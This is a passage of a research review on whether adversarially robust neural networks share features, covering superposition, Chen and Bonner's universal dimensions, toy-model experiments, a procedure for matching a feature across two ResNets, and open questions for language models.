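Jones and colleagues make the strongest claim for reuse, that training one robust network in effect trains them all. But their evidence concerns features in the penultimate layer, not the circuits that compute them, and robust networks still differ in their predictions.

Klabunde and colleagues reply that networks probably have both universal and non-universal parts. They suggest that the universal parts are of general interest, while the others are worth studying mainly in networks that matter in their own right. Nobody has yet identified which parts are which, and the division can change. The final classifiers of robust ImageNet1k networks looked non-universal until retraining made most of them agree more. A part can therefore differ between networks because of how training ended rather than because the task allows many solutions.

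Klabunde and colleagues also see a drawback in seeking universality with ever larger perturbation budgets. Extremely robust networks might be similar enough to study as a group, but their accuracy would probably fall so far that they would no longer resemble the networks people use. A slightly robust network is probably a better subject for someone who wants to understand standard networks, because it overlapped more with them in the experiments of Springer and colleagues.

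### What standard networks already share

Similarity among robust networks is less distinctive if standard networks also have much in common. Chen and Bonner (*Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, 2024) looked for shared dimensions in 20 standard ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then tried to predict each component from a weighted sum of another network's activations, using 872 photographs and testing each prediction on images left out of the fit. A component's universality is its median correlation with these predictions across the other networks.

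Most of the 36,596 components scored near 0 for universality, but a small group scored near 1. The same was true of 19 architectures trained on one task and nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks. Shared components appeared at every depth. In the penultimate layers of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports, while the 100 least universal did not.

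Chen and Bonner's result is compatible with the very high CKA that Nanda and colleagues measured between two standard networks. CKA gives most weight to the components along which activations vary most, while Chen and Bonner count every component equally. They found that the high-variance components usually had high universality, with some exceptions. Two standard networks can therefore share most of their large-scale structure and still differ in thousands of minor components.

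Some of the sharing comes from the photographs rather than learning. Untrained networks also had components in common, but these captured coarse patterns of light and dark. Features that occur together could also raise the scores, as they do with CKA. The study included no adversarially trained networks. Applying the same measure to them, on both ordinary and inverted images, would show whether adversarial training increases the number of shared components or mainly removes the unshared ones.

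### The superposition account

Superposition, the overlap between features when a layer represents more of them than it has units, offers a reason to expect robust networks to be easier to read. Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the a_i v_i, and reading feature j from them gives

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

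The sum on the right is interference. Suppose feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. A normal photograph without feature j activates two of the others at strength 1, so the reading for feature j is 0.2. The network can remove this interference by setting any reading below 0.3 to zero. An adversary who activates all 100 at strength 0.05 each raises the reading to 0.5, and the network responds as if feature j were present.

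If the account is right, adversarial training reduces these overlaps. That would help interpretability, because researchers often test a feature by removing its direction from a layer and watching what changes. If the directions for fins and wings overlap by 0.3, removing the fin direction also weakens the reading of a wing by 9%. At half the overlap, the loss is about 2%. But a network with less overlap has room for fewer features, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that this would make some trade-off between robustness and performance unavoidable.

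### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and robustness in both directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and when they increased superposition by making features rarer in the data, the networks generally became easier to attack. In image classifiers they could vary only robustness, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. A PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of an ImageNet network from 126 to 351, as the account predicts, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. They call the network a ResNet-18, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

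Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. He trained toy networks with 20 hidden units to reconstruct 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity (how rarely features are active). The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

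The result is clean largely because of the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the adversary's budget was a tenth of the average length of an input. When one feature in ten is active, that budget is about 0.95, while a weak feature has a strength of at most 0.2, so the adversary could erase or fake any weak feature. Real features probably don't divide so neatly into strong and weak. If the mechanism holds in real networks, robust networks are easier to interpret partly because they represent fewer features.

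The experiment also suggests how two robust networks could have the same features but different weights. If every robust run keeps the same 30 features, it still has to fit them into 20 dimensions, and the random start can affect how it arranges them.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied what determines that arrangement. They trained small linear networks to find which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When the inputs had a strong shared pattern of correlation, the arrangements became nearly identical and the transfer rate rose to 98%. When the hidden layer had room for every class, all 1,000 attempted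 attacks failed.

They then trained vision transformers on four image datasets, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each network, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of class directions. Across five random starts, these tables of similarities correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.89 or more on the other datasets. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions each time.

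These were standard networks, so this kind of agreement between runs doesn't require adversarial training. It can also occur between networks with very different weights. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of their linear networks have the same best attacks if one network's feature directions are a rotation of the other's.

They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, overlaps between class directions predicted the structure of attacks well when the narrow layer had two units (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). They leave the effect of adversarial training on these arrangements to future work.

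Clearer features might still take part in large circuits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses adversarial training in its test, and its title indicates that simple representations don't always come with small circuits. A researcher should therefore measure the two separately.

### Looking for one network's feature in another

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the penultimate layer of robust ResNet-50 A that responds to fish fins, and wants to know whether robust ResNet-50 B has the same feature. The following checks are ordered from least to most effort.

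1. **Confirm the feature in A.** Remove the direction and check that A gets worse at recognising fish but not at recognising chairs. If a sparse autoencoder found the feature, train a second one on A from a different random start. A 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so the first result could be an accident of the tool.
2. **Search B.** Predict the strength of A's feature from B's activations on held-out photographs, first from the best single unit and then from a weighted sum of units. Repeat the search in an untrained network and a standard one to see how high the correlation gets without robustness.
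3. **Separate fins from whatever accompanies them.** Fins usually appear with scales and water. Use photographs of fish with their fins hidden, photographs of fins out of water, and images inverted through A and through B.
4. **Test whether B uses the feature.** Remove the matching direction from B and compare the damage with that from removing a random direction of similar strength.
5. **Repeat with more networks.** One match could be luck. Ten independently trained networks would give a rough idea of how often the feature recurs.
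6. **Trace the circuit again.** Align the units of A and B and compare the weights that compute the feature. If they differ, B needs its own analysis.

If the correlation in step 2 is 0.9 but falls to 0.3 on photographs of fish without visible fins, B has probably learned something that accompanies fins, such as scales, and the explanation of A's feature does not apply to B. If the correlation stays at 0.9 but step 4 has no effect, B represents fins without relying on them to recognise fish. If B passes the first four checks, the researcher can reuse the description of the feature but can't assume anything about the weights behind it.

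Stitching could supplement step 4 by testing whether B's later layers can use A's representation. The researcher should join the networks before the last few layers and train T adversarially. They should also check that the joined network responds to the fin in the same images as B does, since overall accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

### Language and vision-language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. A brief search found no study comparing adversarially trained language models trained from different random initializations. There was no separate search for studies of vision-language models, which process both images and text. Springer and colleagues used one such model, CLIP, but only as a standard network to compare with robust image classifiers.

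In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained standard language models from different random starts and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) were during training. The predictions converged sharply, then diverged. They then slowly converged again in the larger models, faster as size increased, but never did in the smaller ones. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words, such as "the", than for rare words and content words. A comparison of robust language models would therefore need to hold size and training time fixed, and an average over all words could hide large differences on the rare ones.

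van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of a family of language models, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally followed a very similar course from one seed to the next, though a few runs were outliers. That is similarity in how training proceeds, which says little about whether the finished models have the same features or weights. Klabunde and colleagues cite more direct evidence from other studies, which found attention heads (components that move information between words) with the same function in many language models. None of this required adversarial training.

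It is also unclear what a perturbation budget should mean for text, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount but replacing one word can change the meaning of a sentence. The budget could instead limit how much the model's word vectors change, but training against those changes might remove different features than training against changes to the text itself.

The PolyPythias models would be a convenient starting point for an experiment. A researcher could continue training all nine new models of one size, once with an adversary and once without, and compare the 36 pairs in each group. But short adversarial training might hardly move the weights, as in the two-layer network that Allen-Zhu and Li analysed, so a negative result would not rule out an effect of adversarial training from the start.
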